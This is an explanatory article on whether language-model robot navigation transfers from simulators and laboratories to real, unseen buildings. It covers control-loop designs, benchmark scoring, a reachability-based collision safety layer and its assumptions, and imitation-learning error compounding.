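# Does robot navigation by language model work outside the laboratory? Judging transfer to dynamic, cluttered and unseen environments

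## How a language model steers a mobile robot

A mobile robot moves from place to place, on wheels or legs, without a person at the controls. Hospitals, hotels and shopping centres use such robots for deliveries and similar errands. For decades, most of them have navigated by geometry. The robot builds a map from its sensor data and works out its position on the map, and a planning program searches for a path that avoids obstacles.

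This works well when the goal is a point on the map, but people usually give instructions like "go to the sink past the sofa". A purely geometric map doesn't distinguish a sofa from any other solid block. Language models can help by linking ordinary words to the contents of a camera image. Researchers call the task of following a route instruction from camera images vision-and-language navigation, or VLN.

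A language model that steers a robot can give it wrong commands. Much of the evidence that the commands are right comes from simulators, or from laboratories with a few fixed obstacles. Whether that evidence carries over to a building new to the robot depends first on how much of the navigation the language model handles.

The command generator is the language model that outputs the robot's next velocity, step, waypoint (an intermediate point to drive to) or tool call. Some developers use a general model unchanged and write the task and sensor readings into its input (a prompted model). Others train a model further on navigation examples (a fine-tuned model).

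### One instruction through the control loop

Suppose a robot stands at the door of an open-plan flat and someone tells it to go to the sink past the sofa. The loop begins when a camera takes a picture. Many robots also use a depth camera or a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. Software then adds the instruction, the newest picture and usually some earlier pictures to the model's input. The earlier pictures matter because the sofa drops out of view once the robot has passed it, and only they show that this part of the instruction is complete.

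The model returns a command, such as a point on the floor beyond the sofa's arm. Large models are too slow to run motors, so faster components carry out the command. *Robostral Navigate* (2026), a technical report from the French company Mistral AI, describes a model of the same name that has 8 billion parameters and outputs a waypoint once every two seconds. A much smaller network turns the waypoint into a short trajectory ten times a second, and a motion controller issues motor commands a hundred times a second. At half a metre per second, the robot covers a metre between two outputs of the main model, so the faster components have to respond if a child runs into its path during that time.

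After the robot moves, the camera takes a new picture and the loop repeats until the model outputs a stop command. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, points out that each movement also changes the history on which later outputs depend. A wrong turn at the sofa can therefore cause more than a short detour, since the next pictures may show a part of the flat that isn't mentioned in the instruction.

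### Four ways to give the model control

Designs differ in how much of this loop the language model handles. The remaining steps can use geometry, with calculations from measured distances that apply equally in any building. The steps the model handles have to generalise, meaning that its outputs must stay correct for rooms, objects and wordings that appeared in neither the training data nor the developer's trial prompts.

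At one extreme, the model sets the robot's speed directly. The prompt lists range readings as plain numbers, and the model replies with a forward speed and a turning rate. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o do this from 19 or 37 laser ranges, at no more than 1.5 updates a second. Nearly everything depends on the model's ability to generalise, because it has to work out from a row of numbers where the gap is, whether the robot fits through it and how sharply to turn. The readings also don't identify objects, so the model can't use an instruction such as "past the sofa" until another component supplies the sofa's position. Geometry is still handled by the sensor and, if the developer adds one, by a safety layer, a non-language component that checks each command against the obstacles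 and changes or blocks it.

A fine-tuned vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, works from the camera pictures instead. It may output one of a few discrete steps (move forward a fixed distance, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop) or a trajectory. The model in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, outputs eight waypoints at a time, each with a position and a heading. A system is monolithic when one network turns images and an instruction directly into movement commands. Such a network has to learn from examples what a sofa looks like, what "past" implies and how much room to leave around a table leg. The Qwen team used 15.6 million training samples. Their model's distance scale also comes from the data, because the network outputs values from −1 to 1 and software multiplies them by factors that the team computed from the training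 trajectories. Only the controller that follows the trajectory uses explicit geometry.

In a hierarchical system, the model picks a waypoint, such as the open floor beyond the sofa, and a separate mapping and planning system drives the robot there using depth or laser readings. The robot avoids obstacles such as table legs by measuring distance, but the model must still generalise when it matches words to places. If it mistakes a padded bench for the sofa, the robot will drive safely to the wrong spot. Dividing the work this way seems to help outside the simulator. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, measured 51% success on a real robot for a hierarchical system and 22% for a monolithic one.

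Some systems that output waypoints lack this protection. The large model in *Robostral Navigate* points at a pixel in the current camera image, or gives a displacement in metres when the target is out of view. The component below it is a second neural network, which receives the waypoint, the robot's height and radius, and two camera frames, but no map or distance readings. On a real robot, both levels therefore have to generalise.

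The most conservative design leaves conventional navigation intact and lets the language model operate it. Zhang and Ji (2025), in *Research on Navigation Methods Based on LLMs*, gave a model a set of functions to call. One returns the robot's position and another supplies a grid map of the obstacles. A third searches the grid for a path with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and a fourth steers the robot along that path. The model has to pick the right function and the right destination. The search excludes every occupied cell and a margin around each obstacle, whatever the instruction. However, the path is only as reliable as the position and map used to compute it. Zhang and Ji worked in a simulator, which supplied the exact position and the data for the map, whereas a real robot has to estimate both.

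The model can also adjust the planner's settings. In *Learning to Tune Like an Expert*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a model rate the scene on five points, including how dense the pedestrians are and which way they are walking. A small network trained on human experts' settings converts the ratings into nine planner parameters, such as top speed and the margin around obstacles. The planner still handles obstacle avoidance, but the rating and its conversion into settings must generalise, and a bad rating could still make the robot drive too fast in a crowd. The team did not have the language model set the parameters directly because, when asked to do so, such models tended to return values close to the software's defaults, whatever the scene.

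These designs can be combined. In the Qwen team's larger system, one language model plans the errand and calls Qwen-RobotNav as a tool. Qwen-RobotNav is also a learned model, so the tool call does not hand navigation to a geometric planner.

### How researchers score a run

The standard simulated test is R2R-CE (Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments), in which a virtual robot follows written instructions through scanned houses. "Continuous" means that the robot moves freely over the floor. The older R2R test doesn't test driving, because the robot jumps between fixed viewpoints.

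The main measure is the success rate, the share of runs in which the robot stops within a set distance of the goal, usually 3 m. This is generous, because in many kitchens a robot could stop against the wall opposite the sink and still count as having reached it. Papers also differ in how they measure the distance. Wang, Sheng and colleagues define it as a straight line, which may pass through a wall, while *Robostral Navigate* gives its distance errors along the walkable route.

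Success weighted by path length (SPL) also penalises detours:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \cdot \frac{L_i}{\max(P_i,\, L_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $L_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $P_i$ is the distance the robot travelled. If the shortest path to the sink is 8 m and the robot travels 10 m to reach it, the run scores 0.8. A failed run scores 0 regardless of its length.

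Neither number measures collisions. A robot that hits furniture on the way still succeeds if it stops in the right place. The collision rate, the share of runs in which the robot hits something, does measure this, but papers can easily report R2R-CE results without it. *SC²-WM* (2026), a paper on a method for simulated navigation, lists seven standard metrics, none of which counts collisions. According to the paper, the benchmark's virtual robot is 20 cm across and may slide along any obstacle it touches. A robot can therefore have a high success rate on R2R-CE even if it often bumps into furniture. RxR-CE, a companion benchmark with instructions in several languages, uses a robot 36 cm across and forbids sliding.

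### Seen houses, unseen houses and distribution shift

R2R-CE reports validation results separately for "seen" houses, which also supplied training examples, and "unseen" houses, which supplied none. The unseen results are the ones that matter for a robot entering a new building. Strictly, an unseen environment is one that supplied no data for training, prompt tuning or mapping before the test.

A test house can have a new floor plan and still look much like the training houses. *Towards Dual-Brain Minimal Sufficient Representation for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes training and test splits that both run in the Habitat simulator on scans from one collection, Matterport3D. The houses in both splits therefore share a scanning process, rendering software and virtual robot. The reference routes are all shortest paths. The scans are static, so nobody walks through the rooms and no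 furniture moves between runs.

This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained, tuned or tested a system and those in which it is used. The shift from seen to unseen houses in Matterport3D is modest compared with the shift to a hospital corridor at night, with trolleys along one wall and a wet floor. Neither set of houses contains anything like that corridor.

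A robot's own mistakes can also cause a shift. Shortest-path examples never show how to recover from a wrong turn, so after one the model receives images unlike those it was trained on. *Robostral Navigate* describes this effect and a partial remedy, which is a further stage of reinforcement learning where the model learns by trial and error in the simulator. The paper reports that this stage improved the success rate by 4%.

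### Where the field stands in 2026

Scores on the unseen split have risen quickly. Wang, Sheng and colleagues put an early waypoint system from 2021 at 36%. Robostral Navigate, which uses a single ordinary camera, now scores more than twice that. Mistral AI's *Robostral Navigate*, the post that launched the model in July 2026, gives 76.6% on unseen houses and 79.4% on seen ones. The Decoder's *Mistral enters robotics with Robostral Navigate* reported "up to" 79.4% and described the benchmark as a test in unknown environments, so its readers would naturally take the seen score for the unseen one. The technical report gives 77.4% on unseen houses, with an SPL of 74.2%. It also describes far more training data than the launch post (2.4 million simulated routes against about 400,000), which suggests a later version. The best earlier result in the report's comparison is 72.1%, from Qwen-RobotNav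 with several cameras.

Mistral reported these scores itself, from simulator runs that did not test the whole system. In those runs, Habitat's own pathfinder moved the robot between waypoints, replacing the small trajectory network that drives the real machines. The pathfinder plans from the simulator's record of where the floor is, so the 77.4% measures how well the large model places waypoints when a near-perfect pathfinder carries them out. The pathfinder probably also accounts for some of the high SPL, since it takes the shortest route between any two points.

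Even with this help, more than one run in five ended in the wrong place. The reward in the reinforcement-learning stage stops rising once the robot is within 2 m of the goal. That suits a benchmark with a 3 m threshold better than it suits the launch post's example, in which the robot must enter a supply room and stop facing the second shelf.

Mistral has run the model on real hardware, using the same weights on two quite different robots. In its launch post, Mistral claims that the model can navigate a space full of people and of obstacles it did not encounter in training, and includes a video of one long route through a working office. The video shows that the robot can complete the route, but not how often it fails.

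Competitors are taking the same approach with smaller models. In December, NVIDIA (2026) released the 2-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Edge for robotics. The model outputs positions and headings for a separate motion controller. NVIDIA reports that it has the highest success rate on the room-to-room benchmark and two others. The company also published a recipe for adapting the model to a humanoid robot. The recipe uses demonstrations from Matterport3D scenes, and NVIDIA tested the result in simulation.

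## Reading a laboratory result and its assumptions

A laboratory result holds for the conditions of that laboratory. To judge whether it will hold in another building, a reader can list those conditions and check which ones the building shares. Papers usually state some of the conditions as assumptions, but others appear only in the implementation details, a figure caption or the wording of a prompt.

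The paper by Hafez and colleagues is a good one to practise on because they make a strong claim and state most of their assumptions openly. They claim a mathematical guarantee that a robot steered by GPT-4o won't hit anything. Checking for a later version of any such paper is also worthwhile, because authors often add experiments or correct a proof after review. Hafez and colleagues posted theirs on 5 March 2025, and in January 2026 the preprint record still listed only that version.

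### What the team built and tested

The team, mostly from the Technical University of Munich, tested a simulated TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled research robot, in two virtual scenes. One had block-shaped obstacles and the other resembled a furnished house. The team also tested a real JetRacer, a small model car, as it drove among boxes in their laboratory.

For the TurtleBot3, the prompt gave the robot's position, heading and distance to the goal along with the laser ranges. GPT-4o replied with a plan of 3 commands for the TurtleBot3 and 5 for the JetRacer. The robot carried out only the first command before the model planned again. The team set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.1, so the same prompt produces nearly the same reply each time.

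A safety layer checked each plan before it reached the motors. The layer had to predict how the robot would respond to a command, so the team first recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty space. In the laboratory, ten motion-capture cameras tracked the JetRacer's position and orientation, but a delivery robot in a hospital has no such cameras.

In the prompt, Hafez and colleagues also told GPT-4o to choose speeds between 0.1 and 0.5 m/s, because their experiments had shown that it might otherwise output zero. The model was therefore not allowed to stop the robot, and stopping was left to the safety layer. They report that performance depended on the prompt's wording and that some wordings could make planning fail altogether. They obtained their result with GPT-4o and one particular prompt, and a different robot or a newer model may need different wording.

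The team reports no collisions. The JetRacer also reached its goal, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs or the success rate for either machine. The team published its code and videos, so a reader could run the missing trials in the simulator.

### How the safety layer checks a plan

The layer uses reachability analysis, which calculates every position a robot could reach under a given plan when its movements are slightly unpredictable. If none of those positions overlaps an obstacle, the plan is safe. Engineers often base this calculation on equations of the robot's motion. Hafez and colleagues consider such equations hard to get right, so they use recorded driving data instead. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues had built an earlier version for neural networks that learn by trial and error (*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, 2022).

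The recorded data fill three matrices:

$$X_- = [x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}], \qquad U_- = [u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}], \qquad X_+ = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$ (its position, plus the cosine and sine of its heading) and $u_t$ is the command it received (a forward speed and a turning rate). Matching columns of the three matrices give the robot's state at one step, the command it received and its state one step later.

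For each step of a new plan, the software fits a linear formula to these examples and uses it to predict the next state. The prediction will be slightly wrong, so the layer calculates a region instead of a single point. The region is a zonotope, a shape with this definition:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\}$$

The vector $c$ is the centre. Each column of $G$, called a generator, gives a direction and distance that the shape extends on both sides of the centre. A zonotope with centre (2, 1) and generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2) is a rectangle 0.6 wide and 0.4 high. A third, slanted generator turns the rectangle into a hexagon. Zonotopes suit this task because a computer can easily add two of them by adding their centres and putting all the generators in one list.

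The layer uses this addition to build in margins for error, adding three more zonotopes to the linear prediction for the next step. One covers disturbances such as wheel slip, and another covers the largest misfit between the linear formula and the recorded data. The third covers what the robot might do in states between the recorded examples, and extends by $L^{*}\delta/2$ on each side. The Lipschitz constant, $L^{*}$, limits how sharply the robot's response can change when its state or command changes slightly. The distance $\delta$ is chosen so that every possible combination of state and command lies within $\delta$ of a recorded example. The resulting region is an over-approximation, which means it contains every state the robot could reach and some that it couldn't. Each step starts from the previous step's region, so the margins accumulate and the region grows along the plan.

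The layer then tests whether any region overlaps an obstacle. It represents obstacles as constrained zonotopes, which add linear conditions on $\beta$ and can take the shape of any convex polygon. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest limit on the size of the $\beta$ values at which the region and obstacle would share a point. The true limit is 1, so they overlap if the result is 1 or less. A result above 1, such as 1.2, means there is some room between them.

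When there is an overlap, the layer calculates how this number would change if the speed or turning rate changed a little. It adjusts the command in the direction that raises the number (gradient descent), brings the result back within the permitted speeds and checks the regions again. If it can't find a safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with its previous safe plan. Every plan the layer accepts must end in a stop, so the robot halts if the layer never finds another.

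### What the theorem assumes

According to the theorem, if the paper's assumptions hold, a robot that starts in a safe state remains safe for as long as the layer adjusts every plan. The proof shows by induction that the robot always has a safe plan. At the start, it can stay where it is. If it has a safe plan at one moment, then at the next either the new plan passes the check or the robot follows the old one, which is still safe.

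The proof doesn't use any property of the language model, so it would hold even if the plans were random. Selim and colleagues began training with a network with random weights and relied on the layer from the first step. A run without collisions is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o interpreted the laser readings correctly.

The proof depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. If one of them is false in a new building, the robot may collide with something, or it may stay safe but stop or take long detours.

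**Obstacles stand still during a run**, though their layout may change between runs. The layer compares the robot's future positions with the obstacles' present positions, so it can't ensure safety if a person walks down the corridor or a door swings open. Falling back to the previous plan doesn't restore safety, because that plan was safe only for the obstacle positions at the time it was checked.

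This assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which describes safe operation "in dynamic and unpredictable environments". The theorem covers unpredictable layouts but not moving obstacles. When stating the assumption, Hafez and colleagues say that their work concerns a single robot and that existing reachability methods for other moving agents could extend it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks to supply safety checks for moving obstacles, and *SanDRA* (Althoff) applies reachability analysis to a language model's decisions for automated vehicles. However, an extension needs its own assumption about how people move, and Hafez and colleagues tested no such extension.

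**The robot senses every obstacle instantly.** The simulated laser scanner in the house returned 19 readings across 90°, or one every 5°. Two metres away, neighbouring beams are about 17 cm apart, so a layer that relied on these readings alone could miss a chair leg. A scanner that measures at one height also misses a tabletop above that height, and a glass door may return no reading at all. The robot is no longer safe in any of these cases, whereas a false obstacle, such as a reflection, only hinders its progress. Hafez and colleagues point out that a developer can use the robot's top speed and braking distance to calculate how far ahead it must detect obstacles. This helps with short sensor range, but not with obstacles the sensor can't detect at any range. Selim and colleagues list the need for accurate perception among their method's limitations and leave sensor error to future work.

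**The robot's position is known to within a set error.** The layer starts from a small region around the measured position, which can be tiny with ten cameras. A robot that estimates its own position needs a larger region. If the developer makes it large enough, the robot stays safe but may treat a passable doorway as blocked. If the region is too small and the obstacle positions come from a map, the robot is no longer safe. A wrong position also gives the language model a wrong distance to the goal.

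**Disturbances stay within known limits.** The 600 steps came from an empty space, and the method assumes that the robot responds the same way everywhere. Thick carpet, a ramp or a freshly mopped floor can push the robot outside its predicted region, where safety is no longer assured. Selim and colleagues note that their formulation doesn't handle sudden changes in the disturbances, though other techniques can detect such a change and supply new limits. Developers can also set wide limits from the start, but the robot then makes less progress.

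**The recorded data cover the robot's possible states and commands.** Since the robot's location is assumed not to matter, the examples have to cover its heading, speed and turning rate. Spread evenly, 600 examples allow only about eight values of each, with headings some 45° apart, so the margin between examples matters a good deal. That margin depends on an estimate of $L^{*}$ from the same data, and the robot may respond more sharply between two examples than in any of them. Selim and colleagues warn that the number of samples this estimate needs rises steeply with the number of dimensions. If the estimate is too low, the calculated regions are too small but look normal, so safety is lost without warning. The same happens when a delivery robot carries a heavy load that the recordings didn't include.

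**Safety depends on the robot being able to stop within a known number of steps and stay stopped.** A heavy load or a downward slope lengthens the braking distance, and safety is lost if the number of steps doesn't allow for that. The low speeds in the paper made braking easy. The safety layer allowed at most 0.1 m/s in "the first step" and 0.5 m/s after that. If this refers to the first step of every plan, which is the one the robot carries out, the TurtleBot3 never moved faster than 0.1 m/s while the layer was active. At ordinary walking speed, about 1.3 m/s, a robot needs far more room to stop, since braking distance grows with the square of speed.

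**The layer checks every plan that could lead to a collision.** The theorem refers to every plan, but to save time, the published algorithm runs the check only when an obstacle is within a set distance. That distance must exceed the distance the robot can travel before the next check plus its braking distance. The guarantee could fail if a developer moves the software to a faster robot without adjusting the set distance.

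### Avoiding collisions and reaching the goal

A safety layer can turn the model's errors into stops. If the model keeps sending the robot towards a cabinet that stands between it and the door, the layer rejects each plan, and the robot stops in front of the cabinet and stays there. It hits nothing, but it doesn't make its delivery either. A collision count of zero is therefore compatible with a model that navigates very badly.

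Hafez and colleagues also had a language model drive with a simpler safety filter that looks only one step ahead, which gives limited evidence about the safety of the model's own commands. This filter needed a 0.5 m margin from obstacles, compared with 0.1 m for the reachability layer, and the model's commands still led to collisions in some cases. The paper doesn't report how many, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

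The main result would have been much more informative with the success rate and the share of commands that the safety layer changed or rejected. Because collisions in a simulator do no damage, a team can also repeat the same runs there with the layer switched off. It could also replace the language model with random commands. If those reached the goal nearly as often, the language model would be contributing little.

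### How long the check takes

The time needed for the check sets another limit on where the method can work. Hafez and colleagues timed it for the TurtleBot3 on an ordinary computer with an Intel i5 processor, varying the number of obstacles and the length of the plan:

| Obstacles | 3-step plan | 5-step plan | 10-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 s | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 0.08 s | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |

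None of these cases involved a collision. The slowest check took more than five times as long as the fastest, but it was still quick compared with the language model. New plans arrive at most 1.5 times a second, or about every 0.67 s. The team calculated that maximum from the token limit on its OpenAI account, so a different account or model could change it.

The table can't be reliably extended to a furnished room, because two obstacle counts aren't enough to show how the time grows. In the 3-step column, if each additional obstacle adds the same amount of time, 30 obstacles would need 0.58 s, which just fits between two plans. If the time follows a power law through the same two measurements, 30 obstacles would need about 0.91 s, which doesn't fit. An office with a few desks and a dozen chairs could easily contain 30 obstacles, especially if the layer treats each chair leg as a separate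 obstacle.

When the check is too slow, the robot falls back on its previous plan and eventually stops. If nothing else is moving, this only delays the robot, but slow replanning is more serious around people.

### Two other ways to validate a system

Some teams test without a safety layer, so the model's mistakes stay visible. *LCLA* (Subedi, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to turn the camera picture and the instruction into numerical features. A small trained network then translates these features into the internal signals of a controller that learned to drive in a simulator, where it had the exact positions of the goal and the obstacles. The team trained the system in one simulated room and tested it in another, then put it on a real TurtleBot without further training.

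The physical robot was tested in a small arena with six starting positions and six places for the target. It had to approach a named object, such as a black chair, with at least one other object present as a distractor. The targets were chairs, plants and bins, all common in the training data. The robot succeeded in 58 of 82 trials (70.7%). Subedi and colleagues ran the same number of trials for each competing method, and the best succeeded in 60.9%.

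These figures support a narrower claim than "the robot can navigate in a new place", because the target always had to be visible and reachable from the start. Subedi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that large or highly dynamic settings remain untested. Success fell from 90.4% in the training room to 80.5% in the second simulated room, while the collision rate rose from 9.6% to 15.5%. In the training room the success and collision rates add up to 100%, so practically every failure there was a collision. The paper gives no collision rate for the real arena, though a building manager would probably ask for that first. The real robot also took less direct routes. Its estimated SPL was 0.522, against 0.804 in the second simulated room, a larger drop than the lower success rate can explain.

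Other papers combine a large simulated test with a short real demonstration. *Enhancing Vision-Language Navigation with Multimodal Event Knowledge from Real-World Indoor Tour Videos* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents STE-VLN, a system that looks up similar scenes in a collection built from more than 320 hours of house-tour videos. On the unseen houses of R2R-CE, it reached 61%, compared with 59% for the planner it builds on.

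For the real-world demonstration, Xu and colleagues mapped an office and gave a wheeled robot instructions such as "I am thirsty, find the water for me". The robot found its way from a corridor to a pantry, with a laser scanner to help it avoid obstacles. The team presents this as successful transfer from simulation to reality, but they show only example runs and give neither a number of trials nor a success rate. The demonstration therefore shows that the system can run on a real robot and complete such an errand at least once, but not how often it would fail. The office also isn't an unseen environment in the strict sense, because the team mapped it first.

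### Questions to ask of any such paper

A reader can check a paper for answers to the following questions before relying on its result. If an answer is missing, the safest course is to assume that the team tested only the easiest case, and to ask the authors.

- Is this the latest version, and do the abstract and conclusion claim more than the assumptions allow?
- Which model, prompt and settings did the team use, and can a user still obtain that model? A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model.
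- Did the test site supply any training data, trial prompts or maps?
- Did the robot estimate its own position, or did cameras or a simulator supply it?
- How did the robot detect obstacles, and which objects in the new building could that sensor miss?
- Did anything other than the robot move during a run?
- How fast did the robot drive, on what floor and with what load? How far does it need to stop under the conditions of the new building?
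- Could the robot see the target from the start, or did it have to search for it?
- How many runs were there, how many failed, and what counted as a success? Even a perfect record over a few runs is weak statistical evidence.
- How often did a safety layer or a human operator change a command or stop the robot?
- How well did the model do without the safety layer, and how well would random commands have done with it?
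- What was the largest number of obstacles in the timing tests, and how many are there in the most crowded room the robot will enter?
- If an assumption fails in the new building, will the robot stop or will it hit something? The assumptions whose failure leads to a collision are the ones to test first.

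## How unfamiliar conditions produce wrong commands

A safety layer can stop a robot before a wrong command causes a collision, but the robot still needs the right command to reach its goal. In a new building, the command generator may not produce it, because the pictures, floor plan, robot or instruction differ from those in training. The robot's mistakes can then lead it into situations even less like those in training.

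### Where training and use can differ

Wang and colleagues, in their survey, describe the command generator as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action $a_t$ from the instruction $I$ and all observations so far, $o_{\le t}$. With a little more notation, the probability of a whole run is:

$$P(\text{run}) = p(m)\; p(I, s_1 \mid m) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Omega(o_t \mid s_t, m)\; \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, I)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, m)$$

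Here $m$ is the building and everything in it, and $s_t$ is the robot's position and heading at step $t$. The sensors turn that state into an observation through $\Omega$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action, and $\mathcal{T}$ determines where the robot ends up. Any factor of this distribution can differ between training and use.

A change of layout affects $p(m)$. *DAgger Diffusion Navigation* (2025), which presents a navigation system called DifNav, reports that R2R-CE contains 90 scanned environments, 61 of which supply training routes. Few houses have a corridor with twelve identical doors, so a model trained on houses has had little training in finding the fifth door.

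A change in a place's appearance changes $\Omega$. The right route through a lobby is the same at noon and at midnight, but the robot's camera images are very different, and a polished floor may reflect the ceiling lights.

Camera height also changes $\Omega$, because a camera at knee height captures the undersides of tables, while one at chest height captures their tops. The robot's width changes which command is correct. Suppose two robots, 30 cm and 60 cm wide, have identical cameras in the same position and face a 50 cm gap. They receive the same picture, but only the narrow one should drive through. A model that receives only pictures and an instruction can't give both robots the right command, and software that looks for unusual pictures won't detect the problem.

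Differences in dynamics change $\mathcal{T}$. In R2R-CE a turn command rotates the robot by 15°, so a right-angle turn takes six commands. If a real robot on carpet turns only 13° each time, it ends the turn 12° short and drifts about a metre to one side over the next five metres, unless the model uses later pictures to correct the error.

Delay has a similar effect. In *Plug-and-Play LLM Knowledge Extraction for Robot Navigation* (2026), a small language model on a TurtleBot3 took 186 milliseconds on average to suggest a speed, while the robot's controller issued a command every 20 milliseconds. In 186 milliseconds, a robot travels 9 cm at half a metre per second and 24 cm at walking pace. The suggestion therefore applies to a place the robot has already left, an error that does not occur in a simulator that pauses for each reply.

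The wording of instructions is part of $p(I, s_1 \mid m)$. R2R-CE has 5,611 routes, each described by three English instructions. A nurse may instead ask a robot to take a box "to whoever's on in the east wing", which includes no landmarks or turns. Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods are highly sensitive to the type of instruction.

Moving a robot from a laboratory to a hospital usually changes all of these factors at once, so a lower success rate there could be due to any of them. Simulated tests that change one factor at a time can help separate their effects.

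### How one wrong command leads to another

The policy $\pi$ is also a factor in the formula. An expert, usually a path-planning program with access to the simulator's map, chooses the actions in a fine-tuned model's training data, but the model chooses them once it is in use. The distribution of states therefore changes as soon as the model makes a mistake, even in a building that supplied training data.

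Suppose the robot turns slightly too early on its way to the sink and stops 30 cm from the back of the sofa, where no training route passed. Its next command is more likely to be wrong than the last one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed how severe this problem can become. Imitation learning means training a model to copy an expert's actions. Developers often treat it as an ordinary prediction task, which assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. That assumption fails because the model's outputs influence its later inputs.

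Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run and $\varepsilon$ the model's average error rate per step in the states the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a step in the wrong direction. Until its first mistake, the model takes the same actions as the expert and so visits the same states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, its error rate at that step along the expert's route. In the worst case the model never recovers and pays the full cost in each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. Adding this up over all steps gives

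$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon ,$$

where $J(\hat\pi)$ is the model's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's.

For 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 25 extra bad steps. If the model's mistakes had no effect on later inputs, it would average half a mistake per run. Doubling the length of the route quadruples the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the number of extra bad steps does grow with the square of $T$. In many tasks it grows more slowly.

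The error rate $\varepsilon$ also depends on the building. Developers estimate it from expert routes in the simulator, but the formula should use the rate along a correct route in the building where the robot will work. Changes in appearance, layout or language raise that rate, and feedback then multiplies the effect.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

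1. The developers train a first model on the expert's runs.
2. They let the model drive, mistakes included, and record the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would take there.
4. They add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train again and return to step 2.

After a few rounds, the training data include the back of the sofa, together with the command that leads away from it.

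The guarantee for this method depends on a recoverability condition. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the cost of the rest of the run if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert controls it from then on. The condition is that for every action, and every state the learner can reach,

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) \;\le\; u .$$

In words, one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost, provided that the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

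The proof compares a series of imaginary runs. In run 0 the expert drives all the way, in run 1 the learner drives the first step and the expert the rest, and so on up to run $T$, which the learner drives alone. Neighbouring runs differ in who controls one step, so the number of bad steps changes only if the learner makes a mistake there, and then by at most $u$. The learner therefore adds at most $uT\varepsilon$ bad steps in total, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. With $u = 5$, 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 2.5 extra bad steps.

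If the robot turns into the wrong corridor, the expert can bring it back in a few steps, so $u$ is small. If it drives down a staircase or through a door that locks behind it, $u$ may be as large as the rest of the run, and the bound is again quadratic. Recoverability therefore depends partly on the building. A flat without stairs may easily meet the condition, while a hospital with fire doors and ramps may not.

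The linear guarantee also requires that the model can fit all the corrections and that the number of training rounds is roughly proportional to $uT$. DifNav's developers ran five rounds.

Small increases in the error rate can sharply reduce success on long runs. If each step has the same probability $p$ of a mistake, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the run, the success rate over $T$ steps is $(1-p)^T$. Over 50 steps, close to the 55 or so in a typical R2R-CE run, raising the error rate from 1% to 3% lowers the success rate from 60.5% to 21.8%, a drop of nearly two thirds.

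This doesn't predict the success rate of any real robot. Real errors are correlated. For example, a model that misreads glass doors will fail on most routes that have one and may succeed on nearly all the others. Many errors are also recoverable, since a robot that turns too far can turn back.

### What newer theory changes

The quadratic bound is no longer the last word on plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for training language models. It penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, and a model that uses the same parameters at every step, they showed that the expected shortfall is of the order

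$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent and $R$ the largest possible total reward. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, $R$ is 1 and the length of the route drops out altogether.

The result requires that the model can represent the expert's policy. That is doubtful in navigation, because a path planner with a complete map can turn towards a room the camera hasn't yet captured. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the effect of this condition on number puzzles and mathematics problems. A language model that could represent its expert matched it by plain imitation, and training on its own outputs added nothing. When the model couldn't represent the expert, plain imitation fell well short. They also proved that this limitation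 can arise in a single-step task, where errors can't accumulate. On this account, teams may be right to train robots on corrections to their own mistakes even where the quadratic argument doesn't apply.

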